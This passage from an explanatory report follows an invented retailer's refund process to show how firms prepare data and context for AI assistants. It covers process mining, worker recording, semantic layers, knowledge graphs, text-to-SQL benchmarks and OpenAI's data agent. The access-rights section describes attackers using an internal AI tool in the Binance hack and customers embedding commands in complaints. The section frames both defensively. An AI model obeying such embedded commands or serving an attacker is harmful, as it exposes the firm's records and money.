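| Check | Ask manager | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ask manager | Approve | 3 | 0.75 |
| Approve | Pay | 10 | 0.91 |

The score indicates how strongly the log supports a fixed order between two steps. It equals (*f* − *b*) / (*f* + *b* + 1), where *f* is the number of times the steps occur in this order and *b* the number of times they occur in reverse. No pair here occurs in reverse, so the score depends only on the number of cases. It is more useful when the order varies. If clerks emailed the customer just before the check five times and just after it four times, the score would be 1/10, and the software would treat the order as unimportant. Without the score, it would draw arrows in both directions, as if clerks looped between the two steps.

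Drawing one arrow for each pair gives a map of the process:

```
receive --9--> check --6---------------> approve --10--> pay
   |             |                        ^  ^
   |             +--3--> ask manager --3--+  |
   +--1--------------------------------------+
```

Comparing such a map with the official procedure is called conformance checking. Suppose the retailer's written rule is that a clerk receives each request, checks it against the order, approves it and pays. Six of the ten cases follow the rule exactly. In three, the clerk also asks the manager, and in one the clerk skips the check. These deviations differ in importance, which a simple count would not show. The skipped check could mean that the shop paid for boots it never got back, whereas asking the manager may only have slowed things down.

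Case 7 took 47 hours and 40 minutes from receipt to payment, and for 46 of those hours it was waiting for the manager.

Ten cases are enough to explain the method but too few to measure rates reliably. One skipped check in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The retailer could run the same count on all 2,000 of a month's requests at almost no extra cost. With thousands of cases and dozens of activities, the map becomes hard to read, so analysts hide the weakest arrows. In the small example, a cut-off at 0.6 would remove only the arrow that bypasses the check, which is the one a manager most needs to see.

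### What the log leaves out

The log records that a clerk asked the manager three times, but not why. A few extra columns, such as the refund amount, can narrow down the reasons. Suppose the three refunds were for $40, $65 and $210. The $150 approval limit could explain only the last. In the other two cases, a loyal customer may have been slightly late, the clerk may have doubted whether the wear was light, or a new clerk may have wanted protection from blame. The actual reason is in somebody's memory or in a conversation, not in the log.

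A step may have happened even if the log has no row for it. The clerk in case 10, for example, may have checked the order on another screen without pressing the button. If clerks enter a whole day's steps at five o'clock, the recorded times are wrong and the sequence may be too. The log also omits customers who gave up before anyone opened a case, and refunds that a colleague settled on the phone with a voucher.

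These gaps matter to anyone who builds an agent from the record. An agent that followed the written rule would never ask the manager, although clerks did so in three cases out of ten. One that copied the log would sometimes pay without checking. The retailer could add a field where clerks give a reason for each referral, but busy people tend to pick the first option on a list. It would probably get better reasons by using the log mainly to pick out unusual cases, and spending ten minutes each week going through a dozen of them with the clerks.

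### Recording screens and clicks

Some software records much finer detail, including clicks, keystrokes, open windows and screenshots. Suppliers call analysing these recordings task mining. At the retailer, a recording might show a clerk opening an order, scrolling back to the customer's first purchase in 2017, and only then approving the refund. The event log would contain only the approval. A firm can use recordings to write instructions for its own AI assistant, or to train a model to operate a computer.

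In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as training data for AI, according to Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that models still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus. Staff could not opt out at first. They feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it.

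*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that in early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month Meta suspended the programme because an engineer had found that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. It was still suspended in September, and Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

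Meta has not explained how it used the data, so the episode provides no evidence that such recordings improve a model. Meta also wasn't mainly seeking organisational context. The retailer doesn't need to teach a model how a drop-down menu works, but it needs to know why the clerk scrolled back to 2017. The episode is better evidence of the risk, since recording whole screens also captures any private material on them.

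A much smaller recording would suit the retailer better. One volunteer could record 20 refunds and explain each decision aloud, which would take about four hours at 12 minutes each. If the refunds were chosen at random, an exception that arises in one request in 20 would have only a 64 per cent chance of appearing (1 − 0.95^20), so the volunteer should include cases marked as unusual in the event log.

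Disputes over recording extend beyond offices. Yadav (2026), in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*, reports that factory workers in India are resisting head cameras that gather training data. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb announced complaints about how Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who train AI, tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026).

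### Why employees hold back what they know

Job security is the most obvious reason. Meta announced its recording programme while it was planning to lay off 10 per cent of its staff worldwide. It promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but this did not reassure employees who expected the data to help replace them. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that the monitoring and the layoffs together had put workers on edge.

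A clerk at the retailer can reason the same way, since refund requests provide the work of two and a half clerks. Suppose she earns $3,500 a month, thinks that explaining her methods would raise her chance of losing the job by ten percentage points, and expects to need four months to find another. Her expected loss is $1,400 (0.10 × 4 × $3,500). A $200 bonus for contributing wouldn't cover that, but a written promise that nobody will lose a job because of the assistant would remove the loss, if she believed it. The retailer would then save less, because it could cut staff only as people left, or would have to find other work for the clerks it no longer needed.

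Pay can also discourage the best workers from sharing their knowledge. At the software company whose support chats trained an assistant, the most skilled fifth of staff became no more productive with it. If a firm awards bonuses by rank, its best clerk lowers her own bonus by teaching the assistant what she knows. Team bonuses would remove that penalty. At the least, the firm should treat the time employees spend explaining their work as part of their working hours.

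Consent means little if refusing could cost someone their job, and US law offers little protection so far. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, describes four new Californian laws. They ban firing or disciplining people by AI alone, AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and tools that track workers' emotions. They also require more information about layoffs caused by AI. As Lansing describes them, none would stop an employer from recording clicks to train a model. Lansing also discusses a report by a coalition of research and labour groups that wants workers to have the right to know about monitoring and to see and correct their data.

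Unions provide some protection. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) presents a survey of union members about contract terms that cover such tools.

A firm can order employees to run recording software, but it can't make them explain their reasoning. The most useful knowledge is therefore the easiest to withhold, and nobody can tell from a log that a clerk has left something out. Clerks also have reasons to share what they know. Experienced ones may be tired of answering the same questions, and new ones want to learn. They are more likely to share if the firm settles what will happen to their jobs before it asks for anything.

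### Whether firms must digitise first

Many consultants and software suppliers argue that AI can't help a firm until its data are in order. A typical report, covered in *Most organizations do not have an AI investment problem* (Hale, 2026), concludes that companies of every size need to reinvest in their data platforms. Data on which firms adopt AI are better evidence than suppliers' surveys of data readiness.

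The best early evidence comes from a US Census Bureau survey sent to more than 850,000 firms about the technology they used in 2017. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6 per cent used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning or voice recognition. Firms that did were more likely to rely heavily on digital information and on cloud computing (storage and computing power rented over the internet).

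The survey covers a single year, so it shows which technologies firms used together, not which they adopted first. The result fits a sequence in which firms adopt digital records, then cloud computing, then AI. Most AI users probably had digital records first, because such records were common long before AI was. That doesn't make the records a requirement for AI, since firms also had other older technology, such as telephones, before they adopted AI.

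Digital records alone are not enough. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mandatory survey of about 28,500 US manufacturing plants. Digitisation was widespread, but only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021. AI use was associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics (software that forecasts from past data), but not with older on-premises computer systems. A firm therefore has no reason to expect that buying more of these older systems will lead to AI use.

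*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) comes closer to showing a sequence. It uses US job advertisements to test whether firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic later sought more people with generative AI skills. Because firms that like new technology might do both, Schubert looked at remote hiring prompted by competition from rivals for the same workers that were likely to offer remote work. A rise of ten percentage points in remote hiring in 2021–22 increased the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points.

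One reason Schubert offers is that remote work made firms invest in data systems, cloud access and security, which generative AI can also use. Another is that remote work led them to hire technical and managerial staff. The second reason has as much to do with expertise as with records, and the study can't fully separate the two. Job advertisements also show what skills a firm wants, but not whether it gets value from AI.

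Generative AI may need less data preparation than earlier kinds of AI. A firm that wants a model to predict which boots customers will return must train it on thousands of its own past orders in a consistent format. A language model can already read a complaint asking for a refund, so it needs only the records relevant to that refund.

Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Who Adopts AI?*, writing that generative AI "requires minimal firm-level infrastructure". They assume this rather than estimate it. They surveyed Danish firms with at least five employees in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records. About half of the firms used generative AI in 2024, while 31 per cent used at least one of four older AI technologies. This gap fits the assumption, but the researchers note that the generative AI figure may partly reflect employees using public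 tools such as ChatGPT on their own.

But the study also found that firms with more digital records were more likely to use AI. Pulito and colleagues scored each firm from 0 to 18 on how much of its information it stored digitally in six areas, including finance, marketing and customer feedback. A score one standard deviation higher (between four and five points) was associated with an 8 to 10 percentage point higher chance of using the older kinds of AI. The pattern for generative AI was similar. Firms that relied on cloud services were also more likely to use both kinds of AI.

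The researchers advise particular caution with these results, because they measured digital records and cloud use in the same survey as AI use. A firm may have improved its records because it was adopting AI. Some cloud services now come with AI built in, so the survey may count one purchase twice.

Firms that used the older kinds of AI scored 13.7 on average and firms that did not scored 10.8, but scores varied widely in both groups. A randomly chosen AI user would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user only about two times in three. Firms with poorer records are less likely to use AI, but poorer records do not rule it out.

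Good management may matter as much as data. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, report that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to adopt robotics or specialised software. In the survey of US plants, AI use was also higher where managers ran production in a structured way. Such firms may find it easier to hand some work over to AI because they already know how that work is done, though neither result shows that this is the reason.

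All of these studies concern whether firms use AI, so a firm where a clerk asks ChatGPT to soften an email counts as much as one with a working refund assistant, even though only the refund assistant needs company records. For firms that want results on a specific task, the evidence supports digitising the records that task uses, but gives little support to waiting until everything else is in order.

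### Starting with one process

For the retailer, that means refunds. Connecting the order database, writing down how much leeway clerks have and correcting the approver's name would take a few days. If all three fixes work, the assistant would give 80 right answers in 100, up from 62. At that rate, it would correctly handle another 360 requests a month, which now take the clerks 72 hours. Promises made by phone could come next, once staff are used to noting them.

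Suppose the retailer instead spent two years cleaning up all its data, from supplier contracts to personnel files. It would save the same 72 hours a month, but only after two years, forgoing about 1,700 hours of clerks' time (24 × 72). It would also have to guess which records AI needs, whereas the refund test has already identified several.

A good first process happens often, has a right answer that experienced staff agree on, and already leaves most of its records in digital form. Mistakes should also be easy to reverse. Refunds meet these conditions fairly well, although a customer may shop elsewhere without complaining if the assistant wrongly refuses them. It helps if the team is willing to take part. Because a single process involves only a handful of clerks, the retailer can promise each of them what will happen to their job.

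Starting small has drawbacks. Each project may build its own connection to the same database and its own list of customers, so after ten projects the firm could have ten lists that disagree. The saving from one process is also tiny, about 0.1% of the hours the retailer's staff work in a month, so a firm that stops there will see no effect in its accounts.

The retailer can limit the first problem by building the order database and customer matching properly at the start, so that other projects can reuse them. Exchanges, complaints and late deliveries all depend on both. The supplier contracts can stay in their filing cabinet until a task needs them.

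## Putting the organisation's knowledge in a form AI can use

Even after the invented retailer has connected its databases and written down its habits, the assistant still has to find the right fact for each request and interpret it correctly. To help with this, firms put their knowledge into four main forms: documents that software can search, a semantic layer (an agreed, machine-readable set of definitions for business terms), a knowledge graph (a store of things and the named relations between them), and a memory of past corrections.

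One refund rule shows how they differ. Suppose the clerks agree that customers of at least five years may return an item up to 14 days late, which gives them 44 days instead of 30. The shop's move to a new computer system in 2022 reset the date on every existing account to the day of the move. The customer with the boots has ordered since 2017, but her account appears to be four years old. An assistant that relied on the account date would refuse her and everyone else who needs the extra days, about 100 requests a month at the rate the retailer found in its test.

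### Searching documents

The easiest way to record a rule is to write it as a sentence, such as "Customers of five years or more may return items up to 14 days late" in the returns guide. Retrieval software finds the passages closest in meaning to a request by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar lists.

In a simplified example, two numbers represent each text. The first reflects how much the text concerns footwear and the second how much it concerns return deadlines. The request about the boots is (0.8, 0.6). If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, as they do here (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), the similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

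| Passage | Numbers | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day limit for shoes | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| How to care for leather boots | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| The leeway for customers of five years | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If the software passes on only the two closest passages, the assistant receives text about leather care but not about the leeway. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but they can fail in the same way when an exception and a question use different words.

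Avini and Trez describe several refinements. One trains the model to decide when to search and to criticise its own answer. Another adds a step that rates the passages and searches again if they are poor. A third has the model write an imaginary answer and searches for passages that resemble it. That might help with the boots, since an imaginary answer about a late return would probably mention exceptions. But none of these refinements would avoid the trap in the data, because the guide does not say how to count the five years.

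Retrieval suits policies, explanations and past correspondence, where somebody has already written the answer down. It works poorly for counting. To find out how many long-standing customers returned boots last year, the assistant would have to query the order database, because no passage contains that number. Most of the upkeep is removing old versions, such as the 2019 policy. For a single process, a firm can instead put the main rules in a context file, a short guide that the agent reads before it starts.

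### Defining terms in a semantic layer

A semantic layer would specify what the guide leaves open:

```
term:      long-standing customer
meaning:   first paid order at least 5 years before the request
use:       order_date in the orders table
avoid:     account_created in the customers table
owner:     head of customer service

term:      return limit
meaning:   44 days for a long-standing customer, otherwise 30
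```

To build the layer, somebody collects the terms that staff use and finds out where departments disagree about them. A manager then settles each definition, an engineer ties it to particular columns in the database, and both check the results against cases they know. When the boots request comes in, the assistant looks up this customer's return limit through the layer. Software translates this lookup into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and sends back "44 days". The assistant compares this with the 41 days and determines that the return is in time.

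Without the layer, the model would have to write the SQL itself and guess which date to use. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the layer as replacing an ill-posed translation problem with a better-posed one, in which the model only has to match a question to approved terms.

The layer also restricts how software may combine tables. Suppose a customer paid for a $180 order in two instalments of $90, and the shop sent it in two parcels. A query that joins payments to parcels by order number produces four rows, one for every pairing, so the payments add up to $360. The query runs without an error, so the mistake can easily go unnoticed. The layer prevents it by forbidding the join.

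A firm can put the definitions in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or have software enforce them. *GROUND* (2026) tested software enforcement of approved definitions and data-access rules in a system that generates SQL. The properties that software enforced held equally across models and runs. However, the system still depended on the model to notice when a question used an undefined term and to ask what it meant. At the retailer, the layer would therefore apply the approved definition of "long-standing customer" but might not stop the assistant from inventing one for "loyal customer".

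A semantic layer suits measures that many people use, such as revenue or active customers. If a definition is wrong, the layer produces the same wrong answer everywhere. Most of the effort goes into getting people to agree on definitions, and they have to do this again whenever the business changes. Moving definitions between suppliers may also be difficult. The Information reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Databricks, SAP and other software companies were fighting over control of this layer. It also reported that Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain, credits such data with improving its AI agents, though a company's praise for its own project is weak evidence.

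### Linking facts in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores the rule as a set of links:

| Thing | Relation | Thing |
|---|---|---|
| Late-return leeway | extends | 30-day limit |
| Late-return leeway | adds | 14 days |
| Late-return leeway | applies to | Long-standing customers |
| Customer 5518 | belongs to | Long-standing customers |
| Customer 5518 | placed | Order 20931 |
| Order 20931 | falls under | 30-day limit |

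The software starts at order 20931 and follows its link to the 30-day limit. It finds that the leeway extends this limit, checks that customer 5518 belongs to the right group, and adds 14 days. The request and the rule don't need to share any wording, so the problem with the toy embeddings doesn't arise. The links it followed also serve as an explanation of the decision.

Building a graph starts with an ontology, a list of the kinds of things and relations that the graph may contain. Engineers then map each database column to the ontology, extract further links from documents, and merge records that refer to the same person or product. Palantir, an American data software company, uses "ontology" more broadly, as the name of a product that also covers actions. Such a system's model of the business would include the action "issue refund" and the people who may do it.

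Graphs suit questions that take several steps to answer, such as who can approve a $180 refund while the team leader is on holiday. They can also help with questions about a whole collection of documents. Avini and Trez cite GraphRAG, a method that extracts a graph from a firm's texts and summarises the graph's clusters in advance. It outperformed a search by similarity alone on questions about a collection's overall themes.

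But a graph takes more skill to build than a list of definitions, and its errors affect more answers. If software wrongly merges a mother's and daughter's records, the daughter's record will include her mother's five years, returns and complaints. Missing links are harder to spot. If nobody links a new customer group to the leeway, the software finds no extension and refuses the refund, as if the rule didn't exist. The retailer also has to decide what happens to a link when an approver leaves, and the staff handbook has already been wrong about this once.

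### Remembering corrections

A memory grows out of use. Suppose the assistant relies on the account date, refuses the customer, and a clerk called Priya corrects it. The software offers to save a note:

> For all refund requests, we use the first paid order to check whether someone is a long-standing customer, because account dates are wrong for anyone who joined before the 2022 move. Priya saved this note on 4 May.

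When a similar request arrives, the software searches the notes and gives the relevant ones to the model. *AgentSM* (2026) also uses this idea, letting a database agent look up records of how it handled earlier tasks.

Memory is useful for exceptions that nobody would think to write down beforehand, but it also spreads mistakes easily. For example, the retailer's clerks disagree about worn boots. If the strictest clerk corrects the assistant first, her habit becomes the firm's rule without anyone in charge deciding that it should. The retailer could limit this by keeping personal notes separate from shared ones and having the team leader approve each shared note. Notes also need an expiry date or a regular review, because a note about the 2022 move becomes harmful once somebody repairs the account dates and changes what the column means.

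### Choosing between the forms

The hours in this table are guesses for the invented retailer's refund process, and they depend heavily on how tidy its records already are.

| Form | To set up | Upkeep a month | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable documents | 10 hours | 1 hour | Reading 60 documents at 10 minutes each, then removing old ones |
| Semantic layer | 30 hours | 2 hours | Agreeing 15 terms at two hours each, then revising them |
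| Knowledge graph | 100 hours | 8 hours | Designing the ontology, matching records, repairing links |
| Memory | 5 hours | 1 hour | Reviewing 20 new notes a month at 3 minutes each |

The three less time-consuming forms would together take 45 hours to set up and four hours a month to maintain. The retailer's first three fixes should save 72 hours of clerks' time a month, so the work looks worthwhile. A graph is hard to justify for refunds alone, since they involve only four systems and a handful of rules. It is easier to justify if exchanges, complaints and deliveries all use the same customers, orders and approvers.

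### How well AI answers questions from company databases

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a correct database query. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 10.1 per cent of the tasks in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which uses large databases of the kind businesses have, compared with 86.6 per cent in the simpler Spider 1.0. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model at the time, solved 17.1 per cent of the Spider 2.0 tasks.

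Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table shows scores from the public ranking as of 31 May 2026 for one track of the test, which has 547 questions and supplies well-prepared descriptions of the databases.

| System | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spider-Agent, XLANG Lab's own basic agent | GPT-4o | 13.0 |
| Spider-Agent | o1-preview | 23.6 |
| Spider-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8 |
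| WindAgent, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.4 |
| Ask Data, from AT&T and RelationalAI, with a knowledge graph | Not listed | 86.3 |
| Native mini, the top entry | Not listed | 90.3 |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model in both cases, changing the agent raised the score by about 36 points. A firm whose database assistant gives bad answers may therefore gain a lot by changing how the assistant looks for tables and checks its work, before the firm pays for a better model.

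A score of 90 overstates what a firm should expect on its own data. XLANG Lab published the correct answers in December 2024 so that teams could check their own results, and a team can keep adjusting its system until more answers match. A retailer can't do this for the questions it will ask next month, because it has no correct answers to check against.

The databases are also more orderly than many real ones. In *BEAVER*, Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) criticise Spider 2.0 and similar tests for relying on public databases, or on queries from tutorials, forums and earlier tests. They built their own test, with 9,128 questions and 812 tables, from three private data warehouses, which are large databases that organisations keep for analysis. They extracted the structure of real queries from the logs and recombined the parts into new queries, which experts checked. A typical query is more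 than twice as long as one in Spider 2.0.

One question is about rooms in the "Stata building" at a university. The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number, so the system has to find a separate table of buildings, work out that the name refers to the Ray and Maria Stata Center, and use its number, 32. It must also match a room column to a column called MEET_PLACE in the course catalogue, though nothing in the database links them. An employee who had worked there for a year might already know all this.

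In a later version of the test, agents using GPT-5.2, the model behind OpenAI's data agent, answered 10.8 per cent of questions correctly. Chen and colleagues then gave the agents human-written hints on five parts of the task: which tables to use, how they join, which columns match the words in the question, what local names and codes mean, and how to break the question into steps. Accuracy rose to 30.1 per cent.

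An answer counts only if every part is right, which lowers the scores. If a system did each of five independent parts correctly 64 per cent of the time, it would get the whole answer right only 11 per cent of the time (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107). Perfecting one part would raise that to just 17 per cent.

The hints tripled accuracy, which supports the view that missing context holds AI back. But they also included the breakdown into steps, which is part of the reasoning and which a firm wouldn't normally have on record. Even with the hints, about 70 per cent of answers were wrong, partly because the models mishandled grouping, ordering and advanced database functions, so context alone would not have been enough for that model. Stronger models have appeared since and probably do better.

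A firm can't use either ranking to tell how accurate a model will be on its own data. *BenchPress* (2025), which also worked with private company queries, found that several queries could often answer the same question in MIT's data warehouse, because the warehouse's tables overlap in meaning. It concludes that organisations must test any model on their own data, in a secure environment, before relying on it.

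### Whether definitions and graphs improve the answers

The best-known test of a knowledge graph, *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), put business questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 answered 16.7 per cent correctly when it wrote SQL for the database directly, and 54.2 per cent when it queried a graph built over the same database. A follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), checked each query against the ontology and had the model repair those that broke its rules. For example, a query that asked which order had placed a customer would fail the check. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent. The system answered "I don't know" to another 8 per cent of questions and got about 20 per cent wrong.

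The comparison changed two things at once. The graph version stored the data as links and came with an ontology that described what the business terms meant. The SQL version had no such description. Either change could have produced the gain, so the result doesn't show that firms need graphs. The 2023 paper concludes more broadly that firms should invest in context for their databases.

A newer experiment suggests that the description matters a great deal even without a graph. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three leading models the same questions with and without a semantic-layer document. The document was only about 4 kilobytes long, roughly two pages, according to *GROUND*. It raised the models' scores from between 45.5 and 50.5 per cent to between 67.7 and 68.7 per cent, and the remaining differences between models were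 too small to distinguish from chance.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but they have published their code and data for others to check. Their conclusion that the document mattered and the choice of model didn't holds only for models of similar strength, the only kind they compared. Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, so a manager who acts on an answer should be able to see how the system produced it.

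The AT&T and RelationalAI entry on Spider 2.0 did very well with a graph, but this doesn't show that the graph was responsible. The top entry scored four points higher, and others without a graph in their names came close behind. For the retailer, the evidence favours writing definitions before considering a graph.

### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how OpenAI combined these forms for its own staff. The company's data platform holds 70,000 datasets and serves more than 3,500 employees. Many of the tables look alike. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how they differed, because some counted logged-out users and others did not.

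Staff ask the agent questions in plain language, through Slack or other tools they already use. It finds tables, writes and runs SQL, and produces an analysis. If a result looks wrong, for example because a query returned no rows, it investigates and tries again. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that two engineers built the agent in three months and that AI wrote 70 per cent of the code.

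The agent draws on six layers of context. The last column gives an equivalent for the refund rule at the invented retailer.

| Layer | What the agent gets | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, how tables derive from one another, past queries | Finance reports that join orders to payments |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables, with known problems | A note that account dates are unreliable |
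| Code | What a table contains and how often it changes, worked out from the program that creates it | The program that moved the accounts in 2022 |
| Institutional knowledge | Slack messages and documents about launches, faults, code names and definitions | The returns guide |
| Memory | Corrections that users or the agent have saved | Priya's note |
| Live queries | A direct look at the data when other information is missing or old | Whether the shop has already paid this refund |

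The code layer is the most unusual. Every day, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, reads the programs that produce important tables. It records what each table is for, what one row stands for, which columns identify a row, and which other tables are similar. Column names don't contain this information. At the retailer, a column called "account_created" looks reliable, but the program that moved the accounts overwrote the original dates, and only its code shows this. Because Codex rereads the programs daily, its descriptions keep up with changes that a human annotator might miss.

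The daily run combines the code descriptions with table usage and human annotations, and stores the result as embeddings. To answer a question, the agent retrieves only the most relevant parts. The documents layer helped the agent trace an apparent drop in one feature's use in December 2025 to a logging fault that had begun on 13 November, so use may not have fallen.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with a question about how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the past 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds because it could go straight to the right tables. That is at least 16 times as fast, but this is one question chosen to make the point, and the times don't show whether the answer was right. In another case, the agent needed an exact piece of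 text buried in the code that controlled an experiment to select the users in it, and a saved correction supplied that text.

#### How OpenAI checks the answers

OpenAI keeps a set of questions about measures it particularly wants to get right. For each one, a person has written an SQL query that produces the correct result. The testing system sends the question to the agent, runs the query the agent writes, and compares both the SQL and the resulting data with the human version. Two different queries can be equally correct, and an extra column may do no harm, so a grading program weighs the differences and returns a score with an explanation. The company runs these tests continually to quickly catch changes that break previously correct answers.

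This resembles the retailer's test with 100 refund requests, except that OpenAI chose its questions for their importance instead of drawing them at random. Such tests are good for detecting when the agent gets worse. They are less useful for measuring how often it correctly answers unanticipated questions, which are presumably a large part of what 3,500 people ask.

OpenAI has not published an overall accuracy figure for the agent. The team that built it told VentureBeat that it saves two to four hours per query, but this is their own estimate. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to present the project favourably, because it sells the model and tools the team used. Its account is useful as a description of a working design, but is much weaker evidence of how well the design works.

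#### What the builders learned

The team first gave the agent all its tools, but overlapping ones confused it, so the team merged some and removed others. Tang told VentureBeat that the agent also did better in the team's tests with less context, if people had selected it carefully. Most past queries are quick looks at a table and teach the agent nothing, so the team gives priority to queries from dashboards and executive reports, where an analyst has already worked out the right way to calculate something.

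Detailed instructions made results worse, because questions that look alike often need different steps. The team now describes the goal and lets the model choose the steps, with one exception. Tang said the model tends to settle on a table too confidently and start the analysis, so the instructions tell it to compare more candidates first. She also said the model is fairly good at judging its own work afterwards. Both can be true, because a completed analysis gives the model more to check than a list of tables does, but its overconfidence in choosing tables is a reason not to rely on its own opinion of an answer.

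Tang told other firms that their data must be clean and annotated, with an agreed source of truth for the agent to read. OpenAI already had much of this, including the programs that create its tables and thousands of queries written by its analysts. A firm that keeps its figures in spreadsheets would have to do more of the work by hand. The time saved would also differ, because an assistant can't save two hours on a refund that takes a clerk 12 minutes.

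### Access rights

Giving an AI assistant access to more of a firm's records makes it more useful but also more dangerous. The simplest way to build one is to give it a single account that can read everything. A clerk could then ask why a colleague was off sick, and the assistant could answer from personnel files that the clerk can't open.

OpenAI's agent queries data with the permissions of the person asking, which is called pass-through access. A user who can't open a table therefore can't reach it through the agent. The service that searches documents applies the same permissions. According to Tang, the agent answers only in private channels or the user's own window, since a reply in a public channel could show restricted figures to everyone in it. It can write only to a temporary area that the company regularly wipes.

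Suppose each of the retailer's 400 employees has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of an account to an attacker. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). If the assistant has a single account with access to everything, an attacker who takes over one employee's account can use the assistant to reach all the firm's records, whereas pass-through access limits the attacker to what that employee could already see.

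The assistant's memory can weaken this protection. If someone in finance corrects the assistant with a figure that only finance may see, and saves the correction for everyone, all staff can see it. Shared notes therefore need the same permissions as the data they came from.

Pass-through access doesn't help much when the attacker has taken over the right person. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after months of preparation. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's report:

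- In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
- In September a fake recruiter approached a second engineer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
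- On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

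Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The other steps, including reused credentials and a permission that was too broad, needed no AI. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two developers without the tool, so it is hard to tell how much it added. Still, a tool that helps an employee find and operate systems quickly will also help anyone who takes over that employee's computer.

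This is a reason to limit what an assistant can do as well as what it can read. Avini and Trez recommend keeping older systems in place and exposing them to a model as controlled tools. The retailer could give its refund assistant tools to look up an order, look up a customer's history and propose a refund. None of these would let it browse the personnel files or change a bank account, whoever gave the instructions. These limits also help protect against customers who write commands to the assistant in their complaints.

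Once the retailer lets the assistant pay small refunds by itself, the $150 approval limit offers little protection, because an attacker could request a thousand refunds of $149. A cap on the daily total works better. If the shop usually refunds roughly $5,300 a day, a $10,000 cap would leave room for a busy day, and any refunds beyond it would wait for a person who can see that something is wrong.

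## Testing whether added context helps

The invented retailer can now give its assistant a connected order database, written rules and agreed definitions, but these don't guarantee better answers. The best evidence on whether context helps comes from programming, because programming agents routinely read a context file before they start and software can check their work. The results conflict. In April 2026 Meta reported that context files had cut its agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or running a search) by about 40 per cent. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found that context files did not generally raise agents' success rates but did increase the cost of running them by more than 20 per cent.

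### Meta's 59 context files

Meta made the files for an internal data-processing system whose code spans more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Meta's agents kept guessing how the system worked and often wrote code that ran but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and mixing them up gave wrong output with no error message. Dozens of values labelled "deprecated", which programmers can normally remove, had to stay because removing them would have broken compatibility with existing data.

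AI agents also wrote the context files. Two agents mapped the code, and then 11 others read all of it and answered five questions about each module, or self-contained part of the program:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns make a build fail?
4. How does it depend on other modules?
5. What know-how is buried in the comments in the code?

Meta learned most from the fifth question. Other agents turned the answers into 59 files of 25 to 35 lines, and more agents criticised and corrected these in three rounds. Each file lists useful commands, the three to five most important code files, the non-obvious patterns and links to related files.

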